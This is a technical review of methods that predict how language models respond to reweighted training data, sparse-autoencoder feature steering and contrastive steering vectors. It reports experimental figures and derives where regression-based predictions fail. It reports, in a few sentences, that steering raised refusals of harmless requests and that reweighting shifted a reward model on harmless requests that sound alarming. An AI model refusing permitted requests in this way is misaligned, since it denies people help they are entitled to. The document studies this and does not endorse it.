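| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | Starts and ends of words | All heads, in the same direction |
| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | Repeated pairs of tokens, against word endings | The induction circuit, against the other heads |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Closing brackets | Five heads, three of them already linked to brackets |

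The induction circuit is a group of heads that continues repeated sequences. For example, it predicts "cat" after "the cat … the". Earlier researchers had located it in this model by other methods, including ablation. The second pattern separated exactly those heads from the rest, and the circuit appeared in the same way in all four models that Baker and colleagues trained from different random starting points. The susceptibilities were also nearly uncorrelated with the change in each token's loss after ablation, so they contained new information. But the match to known heads shows only that the covariances reflect the network's structure. Testing the prediction itself requires changing the data and retraining.

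### Retraining on different data

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, did this by running the calculation in reverse. Let $\chi$ be the table of susceptibilities, $dh$ a change in the weight of each training example, and $d\mu$ the resulting change in the averages of several quantities. Up to a constant,

$$d\mu=\chi\,dh,\qquad dh=\chi^{+}d\mu,$$

where $\chi^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse, which gives the smallest change in the data that produces the wanted $d\mu$. They call this patterning. Gritsun and Branstator had solved the same inverse problem for heating and winds, and here too the inverse magnifies errors in weak patterns.

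Their first target was the induction circuit in the same 3-million-parameter model. They multiplied the training weight of the tokens most associated with it by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models at each setting. When those tokens were removed from the loss, induction heads hardly formed. With extra weight, they formed sooner and more strongly, and models at the highest setting often had three induction heads, while ordinary models had one or sometimes two. The change was in the predicted direction, but one might have guessed anyway that a model learns less about repetition if its training ignores it.

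In a second experiment, Wang and Murfet trained transformers to judge whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. They left out from the training data any strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, so a model could judge every training string correctly either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets. Testing a model on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned, because a model that counts accepts them and scores near zero.

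Among solutions that fit the data equally well, the posterior gives more probability to those whose weights can vary more without raising the loss. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find training examples that should make one of two solutions, counting or nesting, less tolerant of such variation than the other. Adding almost nested strings should favour counting, and adding strings with almost equal counts should favour nesting. Across 100 models trained on each dataset, average accuracy on the omitted strings was 0.310 with the original data, 0.004 with the almost nested strings added and 0.497 with the strings with almost equal counts added.

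Both changes to the training data had an effect in the intended direction, but the second did not work as Wang and Murfet expected. They had predicted that the almost equal strings would make the counting solution less tolerant. Instead, the strings made both solutions more tolerant, with a larger increase for the nesting solution. The linear prediction therefore had the wrong sign for the counting solution's tolerance. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes to the data may have been too large.

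In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) tested a prediction about which data would be easiest to learn from. Their 15-million-parameter transformer generated grids of occupied and empty sites in which an occupied path must connect the bottom to the top. They computed the susceptibility of the loss on sites that had to be occupied for the path to get through, and it implied that the model would learn the rule more easily from sparsely occupied grids. When they retrained the model, it learned to build connecting paths faster from mixtures biased towards sparse grids and slower from mixtures biased towards dense ones. The susceptibility of the loss on all sites together did not show this. It mostly reflected how far a grid's density was from the average in the training data.

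### Correcting a biased reward model

The largest application so far is to a reward model, a network that scores answers so that developers can train a language model to give the ones people prefer. Reward models tend to favour long, elaborately formatted answers. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried to remove this bias from a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B by reweighting its 74,508 training pairs, each a preferred and a rejected answer.

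They measured the bias with RM-Bench, a benchmark in which the model chooses between a right and a wrong answer. The right answer is longer or more formatted in the Easy comparisons, the wrong answer is in the Hard ones, and both have the same style in the Normal ones. The quantities $B$ were the losses on these three sets. They set targets of a higher Easy loss and lower Normal and Hard losses, calculated a weight for every training pair, and retrained the model. In a second version, they set separate targets for five subject areas, which gave fifteen losses. The table gives the percentage correct, averaged over five training runs. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark.

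| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| From three losses | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| From fifteen losses | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points in the first version, mostly in exchange for lower Easy accuracy. On harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, Easy accuracy fell by 44.1 points. Wang and colleagues traced most of this fall to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the preferred answer was at least twice as long. When they reset those pairs to their normal weight, the fall shrank to 13.3 points and the gain on Hard comparisons remained. The fifteen-loss version avoided the problem without this repair, but its RewardBench 2 score dropped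 further.

The weights also worked on models whose covariances nobody had computed. Hard accuracy rose by 16.0 points in Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 points in Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture. At least within a model family, the covariances seem to capture something about the data and not just about one model.

This is good evidence that the method is useful, but weak evidence for the linear prediction. The reweighting was so strong that 5.3 per cent of the pairs received negative weights, which the researchers handled by swapping the preferred and rejected answers. Taken literally, the linear formula predicted that the Normal loss would fall by about 1. A model that scores both answers equally has a loss of only 0.69, and the loss can't go below zero, so it probably couldn't have fallen that far. Normal accuracy dropped slightly. Wang and colleagues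 conclude that linear response gives a useful direction for the change, but that its usefulness at this strength is an empirical finding that the theory doesn't guarantee. They also chose the target and the strength by comparing several on the same benchmarks.

### Real training and the sampled posterior

The theorem is exact for the posterior, but developers train a single network by gradient descent. Wang and Murfet hypothesise that training finds the solutions the posterior favours, which has some theoretical and empirical support. Their retraining results add to that support. The sampler also samples only near one trained network, whereas retraining starts from scratch and may end up far from it. In the bracket task, Wang and Murfet could predict a switch between two solutions because they already had examples of both and could sample around each.

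The choice of $\beta$ widens the gap. For the reward model, $n\beta$ was 300, so $\beta$ was about 0.004 and the sampled distribution had about 250 times the temperature of the ordinary Bayesian posterior.

It is also hard to tell whether the sampler has converged. *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) proves that its estimates of the susceptibility approach the true value as the amount of data grows. But SGLD adds its own error, a bias that persists however long it runs at a fixed step size. According to Wang and colleagues, the usual convergence guarantees also rest on assumptions that probably fail for neural networks, where many directions in weight space leave the loss almost unchanged. Baker and colleagues name the quality of the sampling as their method's main limitation. Even with 400 independent draws, a correlation would have a standard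 error of about 0.05, and successive SGLD draws are not independent.

A sampler can produce misleading covariances, as the simulated magnet shows. At low temperature nearly all the spins point the same way, and the simulation stayed stuck in one of the two orientations, so it recorded covariances close to zero. The true equilibrium distribution includes both orientations, which makes its covariances large. Someone who didn't already know about the other orientation couldn't have detected the error from the recording.

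*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) raises another objection, that work on susceptibilities does not test whether a network's response is reproducible when training actually continues. Truong tested this on a one-layer transformer learning to add numbers modulo 97, by temporarily tripling weight decay, the part of the training rule that steadily shrinks the weights. Truong continued training from each of 114 saved checkpoints three times with different random batches, alongside matching runs with normal weight decay. Reproducibility was scored by comparing the variation between repeats with the differences between checkpoints, with 1 meaning perfectly reproducible. The score was 0.934 after 500 steps and fell over longer periods.

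So the response was real enough to be worth predicting, at least for this push, which did not change the training data. Fifteen statistics of the undisturbed network also helped predict how the response varied within a training run, but they did not reliably identify checkpoints from different runs that would respond alike. Their apparent advantage over simpler measures was 16.1 per cent, but 30 per cent of control tests with shuffled statistics did at least as well.

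There is one setting in which theorists can calculate whether training itself obeys the theorem. Li and Goldenfeld (2026), in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem*, analysed linear regression trained by stochastic gradient descent, without weight decay. Let $\alpha$ be the number of weights divided by the number of training examples. When $\alpha$ is below 1, training settles into an equilibrium and the theorem holds. When $\alpha$ is above 1, a push to the weights never fully dies away. A fraction

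$$\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}$$

of it remains forever, which is half of the push if there are twice as many weights as examples. Physicists call this broken ergodicity: the system never explores all the states open to it and permanently remembers where it started.

The fraction arises because, with $d$ weights and $N$ examples, the data constrain only $N$ directions in weight space. The other $d-N$ directions don't affect the training loss, so gradient descent never moves the weights along them, whichever batches are drawn. A recording of ordinary training would show no fluctuation in those directions, even though new training data can push the weights along them, with a permanent effect.

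SGLD avoids this problem because it adds noise in every direction, but this also makes its fluctuations different from those of real training. Fine-tuning 9 billion weights on 74,508 pairs is far above the threshold in Li and Goldenfeld's theory, though a deep network trained for one pass through the data may not behave like linear regression.

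## Sparse autoencoder features: correlations against measured steering effects

Before steering a model, a researcher normally has a set of ordinary activations but doesn't know their probability distribution. Guo and colleagues ran a regression on such activations and compared its predictions with the measured effects of steering and ablating sparse autoencoder features. They did this because researchers often look for features whose activity rises and falls with a behaviour, then steer with those features and expect the behaviour to change.

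### Three numbers for each feature

The experiment used four open models, each with a sparse autoencoder for the residual stream at one layer.

| Model | Where the autoencoder reads | Features in the autoencoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | Input to block 6 | 24,576 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Layer 12 | 16,384 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Layer 22 | 131,072 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Layer 16 | 32,768 |

The eleven tasks had short, definite answers, such as a country's capital, a person's birthplace, an antonym, the last letter of a word or the sum of two numbers. The output $f$ was the log probability that the model assigned to the right answer, measured in standard deviations for that task. Guo and colleagues supplied the answer text instead of having the models generate it, so steering could not alter later text by changing an early word.

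Guo and colleagues put two prompts in the same group only if the prompts shared a task, an answer and a length in tokens. Without the groups, a regression would mostly compare prompts with different answers and lengths, because differences between groups accounted for a median of 63 to 82 per cent of a pooled coefficient. The drawback is that the groups were small, with three to eleven prompts each in the main analyses. Guo and colleagues chose the features on 7,063 prompts and made their measurements on another 1,755.

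Let $d$ be a feature's direction, scaled to length one, and let $s=d\cdot h$ be the component of the final token's activation along it. For each feature they calculated

$$\beta=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,f)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)},\qquad \alpha=\mathbb{E}\big[d\cdot\nabla f(h)\big],\qquad T=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f(h+\varepsilon d)-f(h-\varepsilon d)}{2\varepsilon}\right].$$

The probe coefficient $\beta$ is the effect the regression predicts for a push of one unit, and it is estimated from recordings alone. Computing the mean gradient $\alpha$ takes one backward pass per prompt. The realised effect $T$ is measured by steering the model with a small $\varepsilon$, equal to a quarter of the standard deviation of $s$ within a group. If the activations were Gaussian and $s$ were uncorrelated with every other direction, all three numbers would agree for a small enough push.

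### How the predictions did

Guo and colleagues selected features in two ways. The first used FDFI, a statistical method that fits one regression on the average activity of all the eligible features and adjusts for the correlations among them. The second took the ten features with the largest probe coefficients for each task. The table gives median ratios, ignoring signs.

| Model | Mean gradient as a share of the coefficient (FDFI features) | Realised effect as a share of the coefficient (largest coefficients) | Realised effect divided by mean gradient (largest coefficients) |
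| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 0.76% | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 0.37% | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 0.25% | 1.001 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 0.34% | 1.000 |

The gradient predicted the effect of small steering steps almost exactly, and it was closer than the regression for all 380 feature-task pairs in the second selection. These steps typically changed the probability of the answer by less than a tenth of a per cent. The gap between the gradient and the regression was just as wide with a second autoencoder, which Guo and colleagues could test on three of the four models.

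Small groups make $\beta$ noisy, so a coefficient can be large by chance. In simulations where the true coefficient equalled the mean gradient and the rest was sampling error, the median ratio for the FDFI features was between 7 and 23 per cent. It was higher than the observed ratio in all 20,000 simulations, so noise can't explain the whole gap. Noise could explain most of the disagreements in sign, though. Among the features with the largest coefficients, the regression had the wrong sign in 21 to 50 per cent of cases, depending on the model, but noise alone would have produced about as many. Among pairs where both $\beta$ and the mean gradient clearly differed from zero, the signs were opposite in 27 of 141 pairs for FDFI features and 22 of 80 for the others.

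Because people usually steer with much larger pushes, Guo and colleagues also tried pushes scaled to each feature's highest activation on the measurement prompts. At that size, the gradient was off by more than half of its own value for 4 to 24 per cent of the FDFI pairs. At five times that size, this rose to 65 to 74 per cent. The gradient was still closer than the regression in at least 95 per cent of cases, but this mainly reflects how far off the regression was. These figures may understate the gradient's error in normal use, where a steering vector points only one way. $T$ compares a push forwards with a push backwards, so any effect that is the same in both directions cancels out.

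For ablations, the gradient on each prompt correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for the regression. The regression scored below chance because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong, and the regression predicts no change whenever the feature is inactive at the final token. An ablation can still have an effect in those cases, because it removes the feature at every token except the first. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about 30 to 37 per cent of the FDFI pairs had a noticeable gradient effect where the regression predicted almost none, nearly always because the feature was never active at the final token. Averaging over all the tokens of the prompt removed almost all of these cases. The regression still overstated the effects, and the gradient effect was on average 6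 to 30 per cent of the change it predicted.

For example, after "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that FDFI ranked first for this task raises that to 0.353. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raises it to 0.403, although this edit moves the activations only a quarter as far. The gradient predicted both changes well. Guo and colleagues picked the example after seeing the overall results, so it illustrates those results but is not further evidence for them.

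### Three sources of error

They also worked out exactly where the regression goes wrong. Let $h$ now hold the activations at every position after the first, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and let $\gamma=\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(h)]$. Extend $d$ with zeros at the other positions. When $s$ happens to be one unit higher in the recordings, the whole activation differs on average by

$$w=\frac{\Sigma d}{d^{\top}\Sigma d}.$$

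Steering moves the activation by $d$, while the recordings show what goes along with a movement of $w$. Adding and subtracting $w\cdot\gamma$ gives

$$\beta-\alpha=\underbrace{\frac{d^{\top}\big(\mathrm{Cov}(h,f)-\Sigma\gamma\big)}{d^{\top}\Sigma d}}_{\text{Stein residual}}+\underbrace{(w-d)\cdot\gamma}_{\text{omitted-variable term}} .$$

This holds for any distribution of activations with finite variances, as long as $f$ is smooth and its gradient has a finite mean square. An ablation makes a different edit $\Delta(h)$ on each prompt. Let $\bar\Delta$ be the average edit, at all positions, and let $a=d\cdot\bar\Delta$ be the average change in $s$. The regression then predicts a change of $a\beta$. In its error, $a$ multiplies the Stein residual, the omitted-variable term becomes $(a\,w-\bar\Delta)\cdot\gamma$, and one has to subtract a third term:

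$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta-\bar\Delta)\cdot(\nabla f-\gamma)\big].$$

They call this the edit-gradient covariance. They take the ingredients from statistics and econometrics and don't mention the fluctuation-dissipation theorem, but each term corresponds mathematically to one of the theorem's conditions.

The Stein residual corresponds to knowing the stationary density. It is zero if the activations are Gaussian, by Stein's lemma, or if $f$ is a linear function plus a constant. When the activations have a smooth non-Gaussian density, the residual is the error from using a Gaussian's score instead of the true density's score.

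The omitted-variable term is the error from not recording everything that matters. It accounted for all of the error in the earlier example of two correlated coordinates, where regressing on the irrelevant one gave a slope of 1.6. Using the inverse of the full covariance matrix removes this term.

The edit-gradient covariance, which is zero for steering, appears because the simple form of the theorem gives every copy of the system the same push. *Top-Level Operational Equilibrium* (2026) applies the general rule to distributed computer systems. Under that rule, the long-run response is a covariance with the score with respect to the strength of the change. That score is different for steering a feature and for ablating it, so one coefficient $\beta$ can be right for both only by chance.

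For FDFI features under steering, the median Stein residual was 58 to 92 per cent as large as the probe coefficient, and the median omitted-variable term was 41 to 59 per cent as large, so correcting only one of them would leave a large error. For ablations, the edit-gradient covariance made up only 2 to 11 per cent of the combined size of the terms, but it still matters a great deal for estimating an ablation's average effect. That effect is the feature's average activity times the average gradient, plus the covariance between activity and gradient, and the covariance was the larger part for 17 to 52 per cent of the pairs. Rarely active features are prone to a large covariance part because their activity varies so much relative to its average.

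### Two clusters of activations

A small example shows how a Stein residual can make up nearly all of a prediction. Suppose an activation has one coordinate, $h$, which is $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability, and the output is $f=\tanh(5h)$. This function climbs steeply near zero and is almost flat on either side. The regression slope is

$$\tanh(5)\approx 0.9999,$$

while the gradient at both points is

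$$5\,\big(1-\tanh^2 5\big)\approx 0.0009 .$$

The regression overstates the effect of a small push about 1,100 times. There are no omitted variables here, and more data would not help.

The regression correctly describes the difference between the clusters, which are two units apart in both $h$ and $f$. But even a push of two units would not have the predicted effect. It would move the lower cluster to where the upper one was, raising $f$ by 2, and move the upper cluster to $h=3$, hardly changing $f$. The average rise would be 1, half of what the regression predicts.

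Now give each cluster some width, say Gaussian scatter with a standard deviation of 0.1. The regression slope is still 0.99 and the mean gradient is about 0.0015. The density is smooth, so the generalised relation applies, and it gives the right answer. Near the cluster centred on $m$, the score satisfies

$$-\frac{\partial\log p}{\partial h}\approx\frac{h-m}{0.01}.$$

This quantity depends only on how far $h$ is from the centre of its own cluster. Correlating $f$ with it amounts to running a separate regression inside each cluster and averaging the slopes, so the distance between the clusters has no effect on the result. Correlations can therefore predict the response to a small push here, but only if they are measured among prompts whose activations are already close together.

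Grouping prompts by answer and length removes some of the most obvious clusters, but the regression still doesn't measure changes over small distances. With so few prompts and so many coordinates, a linear function can fit every point exactly in nearly all of the groups. The Stein residual then compares the slopes of the straight lines between prompts with the slopes of $f$ at the prompts. A large residual means that the output changes much more or much less between prompts than it does near each one. One possible reason for a flat response near a prompt is that later layers cancel small disturbances.

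### Directions the recording does not cover

The earlier example of two prompts showed that a recording can't determine the effect of a push in a direction along which its activations don't vary. Guo and colleagues prove this in general by constructing a second function that fits the recording equally well.

Let $V$ be the set of directions that one can build by combining differences between recorded activations. Pick a vector $\zeta$ at right angles to all of $V$, pick one recorded activation $h_1$, and define

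$$f_\zeta(h)=f(h)+\zeta\cdot(h-h_1).$$

For every recorded $h$, the difference $h-h_1$ lies in $V$, so the added term is zero and $f_\zeta$ gives the same output as $f$. But the effect of a steering vector $d$ is larger by $d\cdot\zeta$ under $f_\zeta$ than under $f$. If part of $d$ lies outside $V$, we can give the effect any size and either sign by choosing $\zeta$ as a multiple of that part.

Assuming that the model responds smoothly does not help, because the added term is linear and leaves the curvature of $f$ unchanged. A known limit on the slope of $f$ would help by ruling out large values of $\zeta$. The gradient avoids the problem entirely because it is computed from the model's weights, which contain information about directions absent from the recording.

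In the groups of prompts tested, more than 99.9 per cent of a typical steering vector's length lay outside $V$. We would expect roughly this result for almost any vector, because eleven prompts provide at most ten directions in a space with between 768 and 4,096 dimensions for every token. We cannot infer from these small groups how much of the space a large and varied collection of prompts would cover. Some directions might stay empty even then, as they do in chaotic systems that settle onto a thin set of states. *Building causation links in stochastic nonlinear systems from data* (2025) notes that the response of such systems has separate contributions from the directions in which nearby states spread apart and those in which they draw together.

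### What a test with the full covariance would involve

Nobody seems to have computed the full Gaussian formula, $d^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mathrm{Cov}(h,f)$, from a large sample of activations and compared its predictions with measured steering effects. Some measurements in this experiment give an idea of what to expect.

Guo and colleagues' estimates of variance inflation suggest that the single-feature regression was unlikely to work. The variance inflation factor for each selected direction is the reciprocal of the share of its natural variation that the other directions can't account for. The median was between 78 and 142, so only about 1 per cent of the variation along a typical feature was independent of the other directions. The regression therefore mostly picked up the effects of whatever else was changing.

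The full formula would have to rely on that 1 per cent, so, other things being equal, it would need about a hundred times as many prompts as the single-feature regression. It might need fewer, since a regression on all the coordinates should leave much less of the output unexplained. Low-variance patterns in climate data similarly require more samples.

The large Stein residuals are a bad sign for the full formula, but they don't measure its error. If $b$ is the vector of coefficients from the full regression, the formula's error for steering along $d$ is $d\cdot(b-\gamma)$. The residual that Guo and colleagues measured is $w\cdot(b-\gamma)$, the same discrepancy along the natural pattern of variation, $w$. When only 1 per cent of a feature's variation is its own, $w$ and $d$ can point in quite different directions, so the error along $d$ could be much smaller or larger than the residual.

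Inverting the covariance matrix within one group would take thousands of prompts with the same answer and length, and pooling the groups would bring back the clusters. A compromise would be to subtract each group's average from its activations and outputs, then estimate a single covariance matrix from what remains. This assumes that activations vary in much the same way in every group. GPT-2 would be the easiest model to start with, because its activation at one position has only 768 coordinates, so a few thousand prompts might give a rough answer. The estimate would still omit the activations at earlier positions.

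Guo and colleagues also ran the regression with 6 to 18 inputs instead of one. Most of these inputs were components along the same direction at other tokens. The coefficient for the final token changed sign in 108 of 361 cases, although the true effect of steering at that token stayed the same.

### Choosing features by correlation

A method that badly misestimates the size of an effect could still be good at finding features worth steering. *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) uses correlations to choose which features to steer. It measures each feature's activity while the model writes an answer and correlates that activity with whether the answer is correct. From each layer, it selects the feature with the highest positive correlation and adds it with a strength equal to its average activity on correct answers.

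This raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 52.2 to 55.5 per cent. Refusals of harmful requests on HarmBench rose from 47 to 74 per cent, although with only 108 samples the result varied a lot between runs. MMLU accuracy fell to about 6 per cent when Cho and colleagues used random features, or shuffled the right and wrong answer labels before computing the correlations.

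So the correlations carried useful information, but it is less clear how well they predict the model's response to steering. Guessing on a four-option test gives 25 per cent, so the controls must have stopped the model from giving usable answers at all, which makes them easy to beat. Much of the gain on MMLU may also come from answering in the required format. When forced to choose one of the four letters, the unsteered model scored 55.4 per cent, compared with 56.3 per cent for the steered model in the same run.

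Cho and colleagues also report two results that come closer to testing linear response. Subtracting the single feature most negatively correlated with success made almost no difference on most benchmarks, and subtracting one such feature per layer cut accuracy on one test of social bias from 75 to 12 per cent. If a feature's correlation with success predicted the sign of its effect, both subtractions should have helped, just as adding a positively correlated feature does. They explain that negatively correlated features are often inactive on correct answers, so subtracting them removes nothing and only adds noise.

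They also tested the positively correlated features on validation data and kept those that improved performance over the unsteered model. In Llama-3.1-8B, 27 of the 31 features passed this test for harmful requests and 24 for MMLU, but only 5 for the harder MMLU-Pro. A positive correlation therefore predicted the sign of the effect fairly well on some tasks and poorly on others.

Refusal rates also did not change in proportion to steering strength. In one run, the model refused 46 per cent of harmful requests without steering, 55 per cent at half strength, 60 per cent at full strength and at one and a half times full strength, and 7.5 per cent at double strength. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 2 per cent without steering to 22 per cent at full strength, so some of the increase in refusals of harmful requests came from a general increase in refusals.

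Guo and colleagues directly compared several methods of choosing features. For 28 combinations of model and task, they used each method to select sets of up to ten features, ablated each set on prompts that most of the methods had not used, and measured how far the answer's log probability moved on average, in standard deviations.

| Basis for choosing the features | Average size of the effect |
| --- | --- |
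| Gradient | 1.07 |
| FDFI | 0.58 |
| Difference in average activity between prompts with high and low outputs | 0.35 |
| Rank test on the same two sets of prompts | 0.14 |
| Correlation with the output | 0.12 |
| Probe coefficient | 0.01 |

The gradient beat plain correlation in all 28 combinations. The probe coefficient did worst, probably because dividing by the variance of $s$ favours directions that hardly vary. Features in those directions are rarely active, so there is little to ablate. FDFI, which adjusts for correlations among features, came closest to the gradient. It beat the gradient on Gemma-2-2B, and the difference between the two across all the models could be due to chance. This is consistent with omitted variables being a large part of the problem, although FDFI also differs from the other methods in other ways.

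FDFI was much worse at ranking the features it had selected. With a small push, its top feature had the largest steering effect in only 4 of 28 cases, where about 3 would be expected by chance. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise finds, across several tasks and steering methods, that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best option.

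How active a feature is also matters for ablation. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B when the model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. Ablating the 16 features whose directions best matched the probe changed the answer for 6.1 per cent of statements. Choosing 16 features by their activity as well as their match with the probe raised this to 17.6 per cent. Neither selection method used a gradient or a trial intervention. Some of the improvement arises because ablating a barely active feature has little effect. Steering adds the same vector whether or not the feature is active, so selecting features by activity would not help in the same way.

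Other researchers have tried to predict the response from the autoencoder's weights. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar et al., 2026) measured the smallest push along each feature that raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. Features whose directions lay close to those of many other features needed smaller pushes, with a rank correlation of −0.55 in the best case. Correlations between features' activities added nothing to the prediction after controlling for how rarely each feature was active. However, this test used only 99 prompts, and many of the features were not active on any of them.

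*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* combined such weight-based measures with recorded activity to predict how many others would be disturbed by steering one feature. For features left out of the fit, the rank correlation between predictions and measurements ranged from 0.38 in Gemma-2-2B to 0.63 in Llama-3.1-8B. The method first has to be fitted to features that have already been steered, whereas a fluctuation-response relation would need no steering at all. The most informative measure also varied across models.

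Even a single steering trial can predict a feature's steering effects better than its usual activity does. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave each feature two scores. Both use the tokens that the feature's direction would make more likely if it fed straight into the model's output. The input score is high if those tokens are also the ones that activate the feature. For the output score, they amplified the feature once, on the neutral prompt "In my experience,", and checked how likely those tokens became.

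The two scores were rarely high for the same feature. One feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B was active on the word "primary" and had a high input score. Weak steering with it did nothing, and strong steering made the model repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero but a high output score, and steering with it produced fluent sentences about hair.

Arad and colleagues then used the output score to filter features on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B, and higher scores are better.

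| Steering method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All features, as the benchmark's creators reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All features, as Arad and colleagues measured | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31, compared with their own measurements. They describe the improvement as nearly threefold because they compare it with the benchmark's original figures.

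## Steering vectors from contrasting prompts: which statistics predict success

The usual steering vector is the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of prompts, so it is itself a statistic of unperturbed activations. It describes how the average activation changes when more of the prompts come from one of the sets. Steering adds that change directly to the activations, which may not have the same effect as changing the prompts.

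### Changing the mix of prompts

Let the label $y$ be 1 for prompts that show a behaviour and 0 for prompts that don't, and let $\pi$ be the fraction with $y=1$. If the two sets have average activations $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$, the overall average is $\pi\mu_+ + (1-\pi)\mu_-$, so

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[h]}{d\pi}=\mu_+-\mu_-=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h,y)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}.$$

The difference of means is therefore exactly the rate at which the average activation changes with $\pi$, the fraction of positive prompts in the mix. Multiplying the weight of every positive prompt by $e^{g}$ is a tilt, and for small $g$ it moves the average activation by $g\,\mathrm{Cov}(h,y)$, as in the static form of the theorem. Dividing the covariance by $\mathrm{Var}(y)$ only converts the change per unit of $g$ into the change per unit of $\pi$.

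Replacing all the negative prompts with positive ones changes the average output $f$ by $\mathbb{E}[f\mid y=1]-\mathbb{E}[f\mid y=0]$. If the prompts influence $f$ only through $h$, adding $d=\mu_+-\mu_-$ to the negative prompts' activations is sure to change the average by the same amount in two cases. The first is when $f$ is a linear function of $h$ plus a constant. The second is when the positive activations have the same distribution as the negative ones, shifted by $d$, and then $f$ can be any function of $h$.

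These conditions can easily fail. Suppose the negative prompts all have $h=0$, half the positive prompts have $h=-1$ and the other half have $h=3$. The difference of means is 1. If the behaviour appears only when $h$ exceeds 2, switching to positive prompts produces it half the time, but adding 1 to the negative activations never produces it.

Contrastive activation addition, a common steering method, departs further from the theorem. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives the example of a question that offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. The method appends the letter of the impatient answer to one copy of the prompt and the letter of the patient answer to another, then subtracts the activations at those letters, where the model is about to write a closing bracket. The steered prompts stop before the letter, where the model still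 has to choose an answer. The recorded activations and the steered ones therefore come from different populations, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the recorded activations predict the response to steering.

### Patterns and filters

A linear probe trained on the same two sets usually points in a different direction from the difference of means. The least-squares probe is $w=\Sigma^{-1}\mathrm{Cov}(h,y)$, which is the difference of means multiplied by the inverse covariance matrix, up to a constant. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) discusses this distinction for brain recordings, using "filter" for a vector such as $w$ that extracts a signal from the data and "pattern" for one that describes how the signal shows up in the data. A filter's weights can mislead a surgeon who needs to know where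 a function originates before deciding where to remove brain tissue.

For example, let $h_1=y+n$ and $h_2=n$, where $y$ is the label and $n$ is noise. The label affects only $h_1$, so the pattern is $(1,0)$. The best filter is $(1,-1)$, because subtracting $h_2$ removes the noise. The filter gives $h_2$ a large weight even though $h_2$ alone contains no information about the label.

The conversion from filter to pattern is

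$$a=\frac{\Sigma\,w}{\mathrm{Var}(w\cdot h)}.$$

Multiplying a linear probe's weights by the data covariance $\Sigma$ gives the probe's pattern. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses this method to find which parts of the cortex contributed to a speech decoder's decisions. A least-squares probe's weights are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}$ times the difference of means, so its pattern is parallel to the difference of means.

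The two directions also differ in language models. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained probes on activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They found that the probes' weights did not generally point along the difference between the two classes, so they built their steering directions from averages instead.

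Which direction is better for steering depends on how one measures the size of a push. Let $b=\Sigma^{-1}\mathrm{Cov}(h,f)$ hold the regression coefficients for the output, and suppose the predicted effect $b\cdot d$ is correct. Among pushes of equal length, the one along $b$, a filter, has the largest effect. But length is a poor measure of how weak a push is. If we instead compare pushes with the same value of

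$$k^2=d^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}d,$$

which measures length in units of natural variation, the largest effect comes from $d\propto\Sigma b=\mathrm{Cov}(h,f)$. This is the pattern for the output. A difference of means uses the label in place of the output, so it is close to this optimum when the label is a good stand-in for the behaviour.

Estimating a filter also takes more data. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) tested both directions on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-27B-IT. The one that uses the inverse covariance was weaker, which the paper attributes to the number of samples needed to estimate a covariance matrix reliably. In Braun's results, a filter fitted to 1,000 activations with 4,096 coordinates separated the two sets completely, even for behaviours that hardly respond to steering. When there are fewer activations than coordinates,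 some direction will separate almost any two sets, including randomly labelled ones, so complete separation is not evidence of a real difference.

### Which vectors work

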